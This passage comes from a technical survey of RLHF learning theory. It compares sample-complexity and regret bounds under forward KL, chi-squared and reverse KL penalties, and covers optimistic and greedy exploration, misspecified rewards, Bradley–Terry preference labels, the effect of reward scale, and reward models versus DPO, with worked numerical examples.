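4. Subtracting the gap from both sides leaves only the remainder, which is at most **(2/β) · E_π*[ (π*/π_ref) · Δ² ]**.

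The last step uses pessimism because the remainder contains a logarithm that can be bounded when Δ ≤ 0 but can grow very large when the learner overestimates a reward.

The resulting sample complexity is of order C* · D²_π* · (log N)/(βε) for a general reward class, and (C*)² · S·A/(βε) for S prompts with A unrelated responses each. Each rate has one more factor of C* than the corresponding result for reverse KL. The paper also proves a lower bound of order S·A/(βε), using a uniform reference policy. This matches the second rate when C* is a constant, but nobody has shown whether the extra factor of C* is necessary.

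Neither bound depends directly on the smallest reference probability. Adding a thousand rare, bad responses creates no large density ratio, because the optimal policy rarely gives them either. But a rare good response can create one. If one response is better than all the others by 1 and β is below 1, the optimal policy gives it with probability at least 1 − β, however rare it is under the reference policy. At β = 0.1 and a reference probability of one in 10,000, C* is about 9,000. Halving the reference probability doubles C*, with no upper limit like the exp(1/β) under reverse KL.

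In the extreme case, the reference policy never gives the good response. The forward KL divergence stays finite, so the optimal policy still gives that response with probability 1 − β, but no dataset from the reference policy can reveal that response's reward. Learning is then impossible unless other responses provide information about that reward or the learner considers only responses that the reference policy can produce.

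Online results for forward KL depend on coverage in a similar way. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for a range of f-divergences, with a constant that is 1 for reverse KL. For forward KL, the constant is the largest density ratio that any reward function in the class can produce, which is a form of all-policy coverage.

### A smaller sample count for a different target

These sample complexities are not directly comparable, because each penalty defines its own objective and its own best policy. Suppose that one response has reward 1 and a reference probability of one in 10,000, and that all the others have reward 0. At β = 0.1:

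| Penalty | Best policy's probability of the good response | Gap of the unchanged reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0.11% | 0.0005 |
| Reverse KL | 69% | 0.116 |
| Forward KL | 90% | 0.67 |

For a target of ε = 0.01, the learner needs no labels under χ² regularization. The best χ² policy earns almost no reward, so the learner can return the reference policy, which also earns almost none. Under reverse KL, the learner has to find the good response, and it needs about 10,000 labels from the reference policy to see that response even once.

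The three penalties nearly agree for small departures from the reference policy because their generators have the same curvature at x = 1, so using the same β for all three is a reasonable starting point. The penalties diverge for large departures. To make the best χ² policy give the good response 69% of the time, β would have to fall to about 0.00015, which would make 1/(βε) almost 700 times larger.

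The same problem affects an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who simulated online learning from preferences with 10 responses and 25 features. They found smaller gaps under a mixture of χ² and reverse KL, with generator x log x + (x − 1)², than under reverse KL alone. Their theory predicts this, since the constant in the regret bound is below 1 for the mixture. But each gap is measured against a different objective, and the mixture has three times the curvature of reverse KL at x = 1. Tripling β under reverse KL alone would also shrink the gap. The experiment supports the predicted constants, but it is not evidence that the mixture produces better responses. Testing that would require comparing both on the same measure, such as raw reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues note that other researchers have found theoretical advantages for χ² penalties on that measure.

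## Exploring online without a coverage assumption

With a reverse KL penalty, the fast rates described so far all require the reference policy to cover certain responses. Even two-stage sampling, which collects some of its labels on new responses, needs coverage because its first stage must reduce the reward error on every response. A learner that chooses new responses in every round can do without this assumption. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the two-stage method, proves that such a learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T.

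### How KL-UCB chooses responses

The algorithm, KL-UCB (for KL-regularized upper confidence bound), repeats three steps in each round:

1. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the scores so far by least squares.
2. Add a bonus b(x, y) to each estimate. The bonus is large for responses about which the existing labels reveal little.
3. Draw a response to the next prompt from the Gibbs policy for r̂ + b, and obtain a score for it.

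To set the bonus, the learner measures its uncertainty about each response. Let U²(x, y) be the largest value of

( g(x, y) − h(x, y) )² / ( λ + Σ (g − h)² )

over all pairs of reward functions g and h in the class, where the sum runs over the responses labeled so far and λ is a positive constant. This resembles the coverage coefficient D²(x, y), but it uses the learner's actual data instead of an average under the reference policy. If any reward function is possible, U² is roughly one over the number of labels on that response.

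The bonus is U times a confidence radius, capped at 1. The squared radius is of order log(N·T), where N is the number of functions in the reward class. With high probability, every raised estimate is then at least the true reward. KL-UCB is therefore *optimistic*, whereas the offline algorithm KL-PCB is pessimistic and lowers each estimate by a similar amount.

### Why optimism measures the error where the labels are

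The second-order bound on the gap contains the mean squared reward error under an intermediate policy π_γ, which lies between the optimal policy and the learner's. Under pessimism, this error is largest at the optimal policy. Optimism reverses the sign of Δ, the error in the reward used for the policy, and the same derivative then shows that the mean squared error increases with γ. It is largest at the policy π_t that the learner actually plays, so

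**J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (1/β) · E_π_t[Δ²].**

An offline learner cannot choose which responses get labeled, so it helps to measure the error under a single fixed policy that the data might cover. An online learner gets labels on responses sampled from π_t. If a reward error makes the right-hand side large, the learner must be sampling the misjudged responses often, and it will soon have labels on them.

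In the earlier example, the optimal policy gives a response 1% of the time at β = 0.1, and the reward estimate for that response is wrong by 0.5. If the estimate is too high, the learner gives the response 60% of the time and loses 0.21 per round, but most of its new labels are for that response. If the estimate is too low, the learner loses only 0.001 per round, but it gives the response about once in 15,000 rounds. It typically loses about 14 in total before it gets a label that corrects the estimate. With the overestimate, the learner would take almost 70 rounds to lose that much and would collect about 40 labels on the response along the way.

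The error Δ lies between 0 and 2b, so the regret is at most 4/β times the sum of the expected squared bonuses. Bounding this sum requires a limit on how long the responses can remain uncertain. The **eluder dimension** d provides one. It is the largest possible value of

Σ min{ 1, U²(x_t, y_t) }

over all sequences of T prompts and responses. A term near 1 means that the earlier labels revealed almost nothing about the new response. With one prompt and K unrelated responses, the i-th label on a response contributes about 1/i, so each response contributes about log T and d is of order K log T. If rewards are linear in m known features, d is of order m log T, however many responses there are.

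Multiplying d by the squared confidence radius gives a regret of order

**(1/β) · d · log(N·T).**

Zhao and colleagues show that earlier online proofs missed this rate in much the same way as the first-order offline analysis, by bounding the regret with the sum of the bonuses instead of the sum of their squares. If the bonus in round t is 1/√t, the bonuses add up to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, while their squares add up to 9.8, or 98 after division by β = 0.1. Over a million rounds, the bonuses add up to about 2,000, and their squares divided by β add up to about 144.

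Both arguments apply to KL-UCB, so Wang and colleagues bound its regret by a term of order min{ d/β, √(dT) }, up to logarithmic factors. As in offline learning, the learner does not need to know which bound is smaller.

### Logarithmic regret without a margin

The logarithmic regret of classical bandit algorithms depends on the margin between the best and second-best responses, and a margin of 0.001 multiplies log T by 1,000. The bound for KL-UCB contains 1/β instead and holds even if the two best responses are equally good. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare β to the margin in this respect. However, the developer chooses β, whereas the margin is an unknown property of the problem.

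Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may be far from optimal in ordinary regret, which counts only reward. For example, suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.1, β = 0.1 and the reference policy is uniform. The optimal regularized policy then gives the worse response 27% of the time. Using this policy in every round produces no regularized regret, but it loses 0.027 of reward per round compared with always giving the better response.

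### The regret for K responses to one prompt

The general bound is loose even in the simplest case. With one prompt and K unrelated responses, both d and log N are of order K log T, so the bound is of order K² log²T/β. One factor of K is unnecessary and comes from the same double counting as in the offline bounds.

Ji and colleagues removed the extra factor in March 2026. Their version of KL-UCB averages the scores for each response and adds a bonus of

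√( 2 log(TK/δ) / n(y) ),

where n(y) is the number of labels on response y and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The squared bonuses on the sampled responses then form K harmonic sums of the type 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which total about K log T. The logarithm in the bonus adds another factor of log T, so the regret is of order **K log²T/β**.

The regret bound in this proof contains the *expected* value of 1/n(y) under each round's policy, while the harmonic sums use the responses the learner drew. The differences have mean zero, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard tool for bounding such sums, only limits their total to about √T, which is much larger than log T. Ji and colleagues instead use Freedman's inequality, which takes the variance of each difference into account. The total variance is at most X, the sum of the expected values. Leaving out smaller terms, they find that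 X is at most about K log T + √X, so X is of order K log T.

They also prove a lower bound of order (K/β) · log(β²T/K). In round t, reward differences of about √(K/t) are still too small to detect. When about half of the responses have rewards this uncertain, the unavoidable loss in that round is of order K/(βt), and summing over rounds gives the logarithm. The size of an undetectable difference shrinks as t grows, but the rewards stay fixed, so the proof draws the uncertain rewards from a continuous interval to ensure that some difference remains undetectable in every round.

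When β is below about √(K/T), the penalty is too weak to help, and the regret is of order √(KT), as it would be without a penalty. With K = 100 and β = 0.1, the penalty starts to help at about K/β² = 10,000 rounds, leaving out logarithms. With logarithms included, the fast-rate upper bound, K log²T/β, falls below the other upper bound, √(KT log T), only after about 57 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The proven advantage of the fast rate can therefore begin much later than the threshold suggests. Ji and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of log T in their upper bound comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability in every round.

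The simulations used four responses, a uniform reference policy and a million rounds, with β set to 0.2, 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 or zero. The regret for each β is the largest over many reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed gradually, and more so for larger β. The predicted threshold for this experiment, √(K/T), is 0.002, so the weakest penalty tested was at the edge of the slow regime.

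### Greedy sampling

The bonus is the hard part of KL-UCB to implement, because computing U requires a search over pairs of reward functions for every response, which is impractical for a neural network. A simpler method, *greedy sampling*, omits the bonus and uses the Gibbs policy for the estimated reward. The learner still draws responses at random from this policy rather than always picking the one with the highest estimated reward.

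Without a KL penalty, a learner that always chooses the option with the highest estimate can keep choosing the worse one. In the earlier example from Foster and Rakhlin, the better option may yield 0 on its first try and never be chosen again. If the estimates are 0 for the better option and 1/2 for the other, the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1 would still choose the better option about once in 150 rounds, so the learner would eventually correct its mistake. At β = 0.05, it would choose the better option only about once in 22,000 rounds.

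*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to prove a regret bound. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability a Gibbs policy gives any response is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times the probability under the reference policy, so the Gibbs policy can still produce every response the reference policy can. In each round of the algorithm, a labeler compares a response from the current greedy policy with one from the reference policy. The regret grows logarithmically with T, as it does for KL-UCB, but with an extra factor exponential in 1/β.

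Their bound still contains the eluder dimension. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that greedy sampling does not need it. For numerical scores, their proof works as follows:

1. By the second-order bound, the gap in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the current estimate under an intermediate Gibbs policy.
2. Least squares keeps the total squared error of this estimate, added up over all the *earlier* policies, at order log(N·T). Its average over those policies is therefore of order log(N·T)/t.
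3. Any two Gibbs policies have a density ratio of at most exp(2/β). The error under the intermediate policy is therefore at most exp(2/β) times this average.
4. Adding 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

The regret is then of order

**(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T).**

Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model give a bound of the same order.

Removing the eluder dimension can make a large difference, because d can be much larger than log N. Suppose at most one of a million responses has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and the learner does not know which response, if any, is the good one. There are about a million candidate reward functions, so log N is only about 14. But the reward of every untried response remains completely uncertain, so d is at least a million over a million rounds. At β = 1, greedy sampling replaces this factor by 7.4 · log T, or about 100. The problem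 is easy at this β if the reference policy is uniform, because the KL penalty for concentrating on the good response is so large that playing the reference policy for a million rounds causes a total regret of only 0.7.

The drawback is the factor exp(2/β). The table below compares the bounds after a million rounds. Each entry omits a constant and a factor of log(N·T).

| | Greedy sampling | KL-UCB, d = 50 | KL-UCB, d = 10,000 |
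|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 102 | 50 | 10,000 |
| β = 0.1 | 67 billion | 500 | 100,000 |

At β = 1, the greedy bound is better whenever d exceeds about 100. At β = 0.1 it is useless, because a learner that plays Gibbs policies can lose at most 2 per round, or two million over a million rounds. The eluder dimension cannot exceed T, because each term in its sum is at most 1. So after a million rounds, the greedy bound can be better than the KL-UCB bound only if β is above about 0.18, whatever the reward class.

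Some exponential factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound for online DPO, which is a form of greedy sampling when rewards are linear in known features. Even with few features, online DPO can need on the order of min{ C*, exp(1/β) } labels to reach a fixed accuracy.

An example with two responses shows why. At β = 0.1, suppose the common response has reward 0, and the other has reward 1 but a reference probability of 1 in 22,000. The optimal policy chooses each about half the time. A greedy learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for both needs about 22,000 rounds to get its first label on the good response, and its total regret by then is about 1,500. An optimistic learner gives the untried response the highest possible reward. As labels reduce the common response's bonus, the policy shifts towards the rare one. With the bonus that Ji and colleagues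 use, the learner would usually try the rare response within a few hundred rounds.

Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cyclic ones. Here the learner estimates how often each response beats another. Wang and colleagues improve the constants in this case. At β = 1, the factor that multiplies the eluder dimension falls from about 8,100 to 2.7. They also give a bound without the eluder dimension, in which the exponential factor is exp(3/β).

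### Experiments with greedy and optimistic learners

Wu and colleagues simulated greedy and optimistic learners at β = 1 with six responses and a small linear model. The two regret curves had nearly the same shape, and the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher.

Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on numerical scores, using three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, and varied β from 2 to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but KL-UCB had lower regret once the penalty became weak.

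This agrees with the predicted trade-off, although the experiment does not test the main benefit of the new theorem. The experiment has only nine combinations of prompt and response, so the eluder dimension is small and can't explain the greedy learner's advantage. A likely reason for the advantage is that KL-UCB spends many early rounds on responses with large bonuses. The size of the bonus could also explain why the better method under a strong penalty differs between the two experiments. In the Bradley–Terry experiment, Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by only 0.3 or 0.5, far below the confidence radius that the theory requires.

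### When the reward class is wrong

The bounds for both kinds of learner assume that the reward class contains the true reward function. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the class. Their algorithm adds ζ to the KL-UCB bonus, which keeps the raised estimates above the true reward. The regret is of order

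(1/β) · [ d · log(N·T) + T·ζ² ].

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average loss per round never falls below order ζ²/β. At β = 0.1, this floor is about 0.001 for ζ = 0.01 and 0.1 for ζ = 0.1. As in offline learning, the floor is much smaller than the error ζ when ζ is much smaller than β.

The algorithm needs to know ζ to compute the bonus. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses and selecting among them, which adds some regret. A larger problem is that ζ is a worst case over every possible response. If a reward model is accurate on all sensible text but wrong by 0.5 on one strange string, ζ is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the bound allows a loss of 2.5 per round, which is more than the largest possible loss. Hong and colleagues leave weaker error measures, preference labels and heavy-tailed reward errors to future work.

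### Using imperfect reward models to explore

Developers often have access to reward models that are only partly right for the task at hand, such as one trained for another language or a stronger language model acting as a judge. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, study how such models can reduce the number of human labels. They start from another consequence of the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any policy π whose density ratio to the reference policy respects the Gibbs limits,

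E_π*[ π*/π ] ≤ 1 + κ · ( J(π*) − J(π) )/β,

where κ is of order exp(2/β). The left-hand side measures how well data from π would cover the optimal policy, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. A policy with a small regularized gap therefore also collects useful data. Without a penalty this fails, since a policy that always gives the second-best response may lose very little reward but never tries the best one.

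The factor κ again makes the result useful only for strong penalties. At β = 1, κ is about 9, and a policy with a gap of 0.01 has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.1. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a coefficient of at most 2 requires a gap below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Huang and colleagues use the inequality to decide which policy should produce the next responses. Each available reward model has its own Gibbs policy, and their algorithm favors the one with the highest estimated value of J under human preferences. The candidates also include a policy trained offline on all labels collected so far. If one of the reward models is good, regret is low in the early rounds. Later, regret grows like √T, without a factor for the eluder dimension or the number of responses. This rate is slow because the proof uses a first-order offline guarantee. They also found that a simpler version, which chooses among policies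 by win rate, was effective on summarization with the language model T5.

### Few labels can still require many samples

KL-UCB needs no coverage assumption to limit the number of labels, but it assumes the learner can sample from the Gibbs policy for any reward. Foster and colleagues show that poor coverage then becomes a computational problem. They count labels separately from *sampling queries*, each of which draws one response from a model without labeling it. In their setting, rewards are linear in m features, and the learner sees a response's features only after drawing it.

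They prove that any algorithm must, on some problem with a single prompt, either collect at least one label for every eight possible responses or make on the order of

min{ exp(β²m/2), exp(1/(2β)), C* }

sampling queries. This holds even if the learner can draw from the Gibbs policy for any linear reward it proposes. In the proof, one hidden response has a high reward. The learner is unlikely to draw it unless it already knows almost exactly how the features determine the reward. It must either search through a number of directions that is exponential in m, or draw about C* responses from the reference policy until the hidden one appears. With enough features, the number of queries at β = 0.05 is of order 22,000 or C*, whichever is smaller. At β = 0.02, the first figure rises to 72 billion.

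SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, needs few labels and keeps the number of samples polynomial in C*. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy but requests labels only for pairs whose features differ substantially from those it has already labeled. Drawing more pairs therefore improves coverage without requiring many more labels. It then repeatedly fits a reward function and draws responses from a modified Gibbs policy, which ignores the estimated reward of any response whose features are still too uncertain. This modification lets the learner produce each response by rejection sampling from about C* reference responses.

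For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε below β, SpannerSampling needs on the order of m²/(βε) labels, up to logarithmic factors, which is a fast rate with no coverage coefficient. With m = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 100,000 labels. The bound on sampling queries is C*/β² times the square of the number of labels, or a trillion times C* for the same values. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the number of queries. Even after training, each response from the learned policy takes about C* draws from the reference model.

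## Reward scale and preference labels

Most of the bounds so far assume rewards between 0 and 1. With numerical scores, this is only a choice of units. Suppose labelers switch from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100, which multiplies every reward and the noise in every score by 100. If the developer also multiplies β by 100, the Gibbs policy stays the same, because it depends on the rewards only through r/β. The regularized gap of every policy also grows by a factor of 100, so a target of ε = 0.01 becomes ε = 1, and the learner needs the same number of labels.

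The formula 1/(βε) does not have this property, since it falls by a factor of 10,000. It leaves out the noise. If a score has standard deviation σ (a number here, not the sigmoid function), the mean squared error of the reward estimate is of order σ²(log N)/n, and the fast rate becomes

**σ² · (log N)/(βε).**

The slow rate becomes σ²(log N)/ε², and the slow and fast rates are still equal when ε is about β. For scores between 0 and B, the standard deviation σ is at most B/2, so the two-stage bound of Zhao and colleagues has a factor of B² in both stages.

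A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the reward range R, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Under the earlier bound C* ≤ exp(R/β), the ratio R/β limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, increasing R from 1 to 10 raises the bound from about 22,000 to about 10⁴³.

### Why comparisons fix the scale

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that labelers prefer the first to the second, so the win probabilities determine the reward differences. A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of their comparisons. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise this to 99.995%, which would describe labelers who choose much more consistently. R therefore measures how decisively labelers prefer the best response to the worst.

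The Bradley–Terry model could include a temperature τ, with win probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ). Multiplying τ, β, ε and all rewards by the same positive number would then leave the problem unchanged. The usual formula sets τ = 1, which fixes the units of reward.

This means the value of β can be interpreted on its own. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the Gibbs policy at β = 1 gives each response exactly as often as labelers prefer it. At β = 0.1, if labelers prefer one response 73% of the time, the policy gives that response 99.995% of the time.

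Typical reward differences need not be large. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, the 72.6% agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers would correspond to a win probability of about 84% and a reward difference of about 1.6. Some tasks have much larger differences. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions with a single correct answer, where the right response should nearly always win.

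### How little a one-sided comparison reveals

Suppose one response wins with probability p and the reward difference is z. The slope of the sigmoid at z, which is the rate at which p rises with z, is

p(1 − p) = 1/(e^z + 2 + e^(−z)).

After n labels on this pair, the observed win rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. To turn an error in the win rate into an error in the reward difference, we divide by the slope. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore about

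**(e^z + 2 + e^(−z))/n.**

A comparison thus works like a numerical score whose noise variance is at least 4 and grows roughly like e^z. The next table shows how many labels are needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.5.

| Reward difference | Win probability | Slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
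| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

In the last row, the worse response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The learner cannot distinguish a reward difference of 10 from one of 12 until it has observed a few of these wins.

The same slope, p(1 − p), also appears in the proofs for general reward classes. Maximum likelihood keeps the total loss in log-likelihood at order log N. A small reward error Δ on a pair causes an expected loss of about p(1 − p)Δ²/2 per label. Dividing by the smallest possible slope gives a mean squared reward error of order e^R(log N)/n, and the second-order bound then gives a fast rate of order e^R · (log N)/(βε).

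This is how reward scale enters the preference version of two-stage sampling. Zhao and colleagues prove a sample complexity of order

e^R · ( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ) · log N,

where D² is the coverage coefficient adapted to reward differences. They describe the sample complexity as 1/ε "when the reward scale is a constant". With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the expression comes to about 54,000 labels for each unit of log N at R = 1, 3 million at R = 5 and 440 million at R = 10. With numerical scores, the factor R² would give only 2 million at R = 10. They attribute the exponential factor to the nonlinearity of the preference model and note that it is common in RLHF theory. Their lower bound for preferences has no such factor, so it leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

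### Two exponential factors

The factor exp(R) is easy to confuse with exp(R/β), the bound on density ratios, which applies with numerical scores too. The factor exp(R) comes from the comparison labels, whatever the value of β. Either can be large while the other is small:

| R | β | exp(R) | exp(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

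Papers that set R = 1 absorb exp(R) into a constant. In Wu and colleagues' offline theorem for greedy sampling from comparisons, the number of labels is proportional to exp(2/β + 1)/(βε). The factor exp(2/β) comes from policy ratios, and the remaining factor of e comes from the slope of the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues also fix rewards between 0 and 1. Their optimistic algorithm for comparisons, BT-UCB, has regret of order min{ d/β, √(dT) } up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension. This bound has no factor exponential in 1/β but does not show how regret grows with R.

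Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that each factor can correspond to a real failure of an online algorithm.

One example of the exp(R/β) dependence concerns VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization), an earlier optimistic method that draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy. The example has one good response with reward 1, two bad responses with reward 0, and a uniform reference policy. VPO favors responses whose reward might be high relative to a fixed baseline policy, which here mostly gives the good response. If the first comparison doesn't include the good response, the learner stays uncertain about how the bad responses compare with it and becomes optimistic about both. It then gives the good response with probability at most exp(−R/β) and keeps comparing the bad responses with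 each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the regularized gap has at least a 16% chance of staying above 1/2 for about 11,000 rounds.

This example shows how an exp(R) dependence can arise under a natural fix, which draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Against the common response, the better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 3,000, so the learner needs thousands of labels to tell them apart. If the learner compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a majority of five labels would identify it with about 99% probability.

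Li and Yan prove that with this sampling rule the regularized gap can stay above 0.01 for min{ 1/q, exp(R)/2 } rounds with probability at least 1/64. Here q is the reference probability of each good response, and the theorem applies when β is at most 1 and q is at least exp(−R/β).

### Improving the opponent

The example suggests comparing good responses with other good responses, but the learner does not know at the start which responses are good. Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO algorithm solves this problem by improving the opponent in stages. It targets the raw reward gap, which is the shortfall in expected reward without a KL penalty.

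Within each stage, a fixed policy called the *sampler* provides one response in every comparison, and the current policy provides the other. The learner fits its policy to the labels with the DPO loss plus a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler, whereas earlier optimistic methods added a bonus for high predicted reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and the labels measure them directly, so bounding the regret in win rate does not require dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. This regret is of order √(dT log N) plus a term proportional to β, where d is now the number of features that determine the win probabilities.

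To convert win rates into rewards, Chen and colleagues prove the following inequality. Let y* be the best response, y the policy's response and y′ the sampler's response. If r(y) exceeds r(y′) by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

With R = 10, a win rate within 0.001 of the best possible guarantees a reward within 0.2 of the best. The condition fails when the sampler is much worse than the policy, which can happen when the sampler is the reference policy.

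Even a poor sampler allows limited progress, however. If the best response beats the sampler almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must also beat the sampler well over half the time, so its reward is higher than the sampler's by at least a constant amount. SE-POPO uses this policy as the next sampler and starts again. After about R stages, the sampler is good enough for the inequality to apply.

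The resulting sample complexity is of order

**d · R⁷ · (log N)/ε²,**

up to logarithmic factors. For moderate R, this is not necessarily smaller than an exponential bound. A first-order analysis that divides by the slope multiplies regret by about e^R and therefore the number of labels by e^(2R). Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^(2R) when R is between about 1.6 and 6.6. At R = 5, the two factors are about 78,000 and 22,000, and at R = 10 they are 10 million and 485 million.

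The rate in ε is slow because the theorem treats the penalty as a source of error. The theorem requires β to be well below 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in a stage. Since T grows like 1/ε², β must be below about ε, where the fast rate disappears.

Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human labelers. They compared it with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and XPO, which has a reward-based bonus. After three rounds of training, the win rates on new prompts from the training distribution were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO, a small advantage for SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with a different judge, the length-adjusted scores were 40.1 for SE-POPO, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. Chen and colleagues did not vary R in these comparisons, so the results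 do not test how the number of labels grows with the reward scale.

Another experiment tests the choice of opponent more directly. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy, or with one from the current policy and one from the initial model. After the third round, the win rates were close, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. The printed table swaps these two rewards, but the accompanying text and the main results show the intended order. This agrees with the theory, since a policy learns little from more comparisons with an opponent it already beats most of the time.

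### Can the rate be fast for large R?

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on R for raw reward at the slow rate. For the regularized gap, no algorithm can achieve both a 1/ε rate and polynomial dependence on R for every reference policy, as a version of the two-response problem shows.

Suppose response A is better than response B by about R, but the reference policy gives A with odds of only exp(−R/β) against B. The reward advantage and the rarity cancel, so the optimal policy gives each response about half the time. If the learner does not know whether the advantage is R + δ or R − δ, hedging costs about δ²/(8β) for small δ, as in the original problem. Only comparisons between A and B are informative, and A wins nearly all of them. By the variance formula, detecting a difference of order δ takes on the order of e^R/δ² labels. Setting the cost equal to ε gives a requirement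 of order

**e^R/(βε).**

A learner that maximizes raw reward only has to identify the better response. With KL regularization, it must also estimate how much better that response is, because the difference in reward determines how far the optimal policy departs from the reference policy.

The example requires an extremely skewed reference policy when β is small. At β = 0.1 and R = 10, the reference probability of A is about 10⁻⁴³. If A instead has a reference probability of one in a million at the same β, a reward advantage of about 1.4 offsets that low probability, and the learner needs only 1.6 times as many labels as for two responses with nearly equal rewards. At β = 1, the same reference probability corresponds to an advantage of 13.8, and the factor is about 250,000. The exponential increase in the number of labels is therefore serious in this example only when coverage is poor and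 β is not small relative to the reward scale set by the labels.

Later work removes the exponential factor under other conditions or for other targets. Li and Yan update the baseline policy in every round and compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, they prove regularized regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with polynomial dependence on the other parameters. Their general bound also contains ratios of reference probabilities, which are exponentially large in the example above. The rate is slow and gets worse as the penalty gets stronger. Reaching an average gap of ε takes about 1/ε^2.1 rounds at β = 0.1 and 1/ε³ at β = 1. The proof appears not to use the curvature that produces the fast rate.

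*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) increases SE-POPO's win-rate bonus for pairs of responses whose features differ in ways that past comparisons have not covered. In theory, the increase is inversely proportional to the smallest slope of the sigmoid, so it can again grow like e^R. In practice, the method uses a value computed from past data instead.

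In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) study preference bandits with general reward classes. They obtain a regret bound without an unfavorable dependence on the slope by using a version of the eluder dimension that accounts for the local slope. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. This does not contradict the two-response example, because their result does not concern the KL-regularized objective.

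Changing the objective from reward to win probability removes R. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a regularized game in which each policy is optimized to produce the preferred response. Its algorithm searches for opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game, and its regret does not depend exponentially on the KL parameter. A variant that needs additional oracles achieves logarithmic regret. But a win-rate objective hardly distinguishes a response that wins 99.3% of the time from one that wins 99.995%, even though their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 5.

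The table below compares the main bounds for comparisons. It leaves out constants, logarithms of T and the factor log N.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Bound | Range of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling (Zhao and colleagues) | Labels, regularized gap | e^R · (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) | R |
| Offline greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | Labels, regularized gap | exp(2/β)/(βε), with data from π_ref | 1 |
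| BT-UCB (Wang and colleagues) | Regularized regret | min{ d/β, √(dT) } | 1 |
| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | Labels, raw reward gap | d · R⁷/ε² | R |

### Reward models and direct preference optimization

Preference labels can train a reward model or, with DPO, the policy itself. An early comparison of the two seemed to show that only DPO had a fast rate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assumed rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. They split the raw reward gap into a cost of regularization and a statistical error. For n offline comparisons, and leaving out coverage factors, the statistical error was of order

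- **√(d_R/n)** for RLHF with a reward model, and
- **d_P/(βn)** for DPO.

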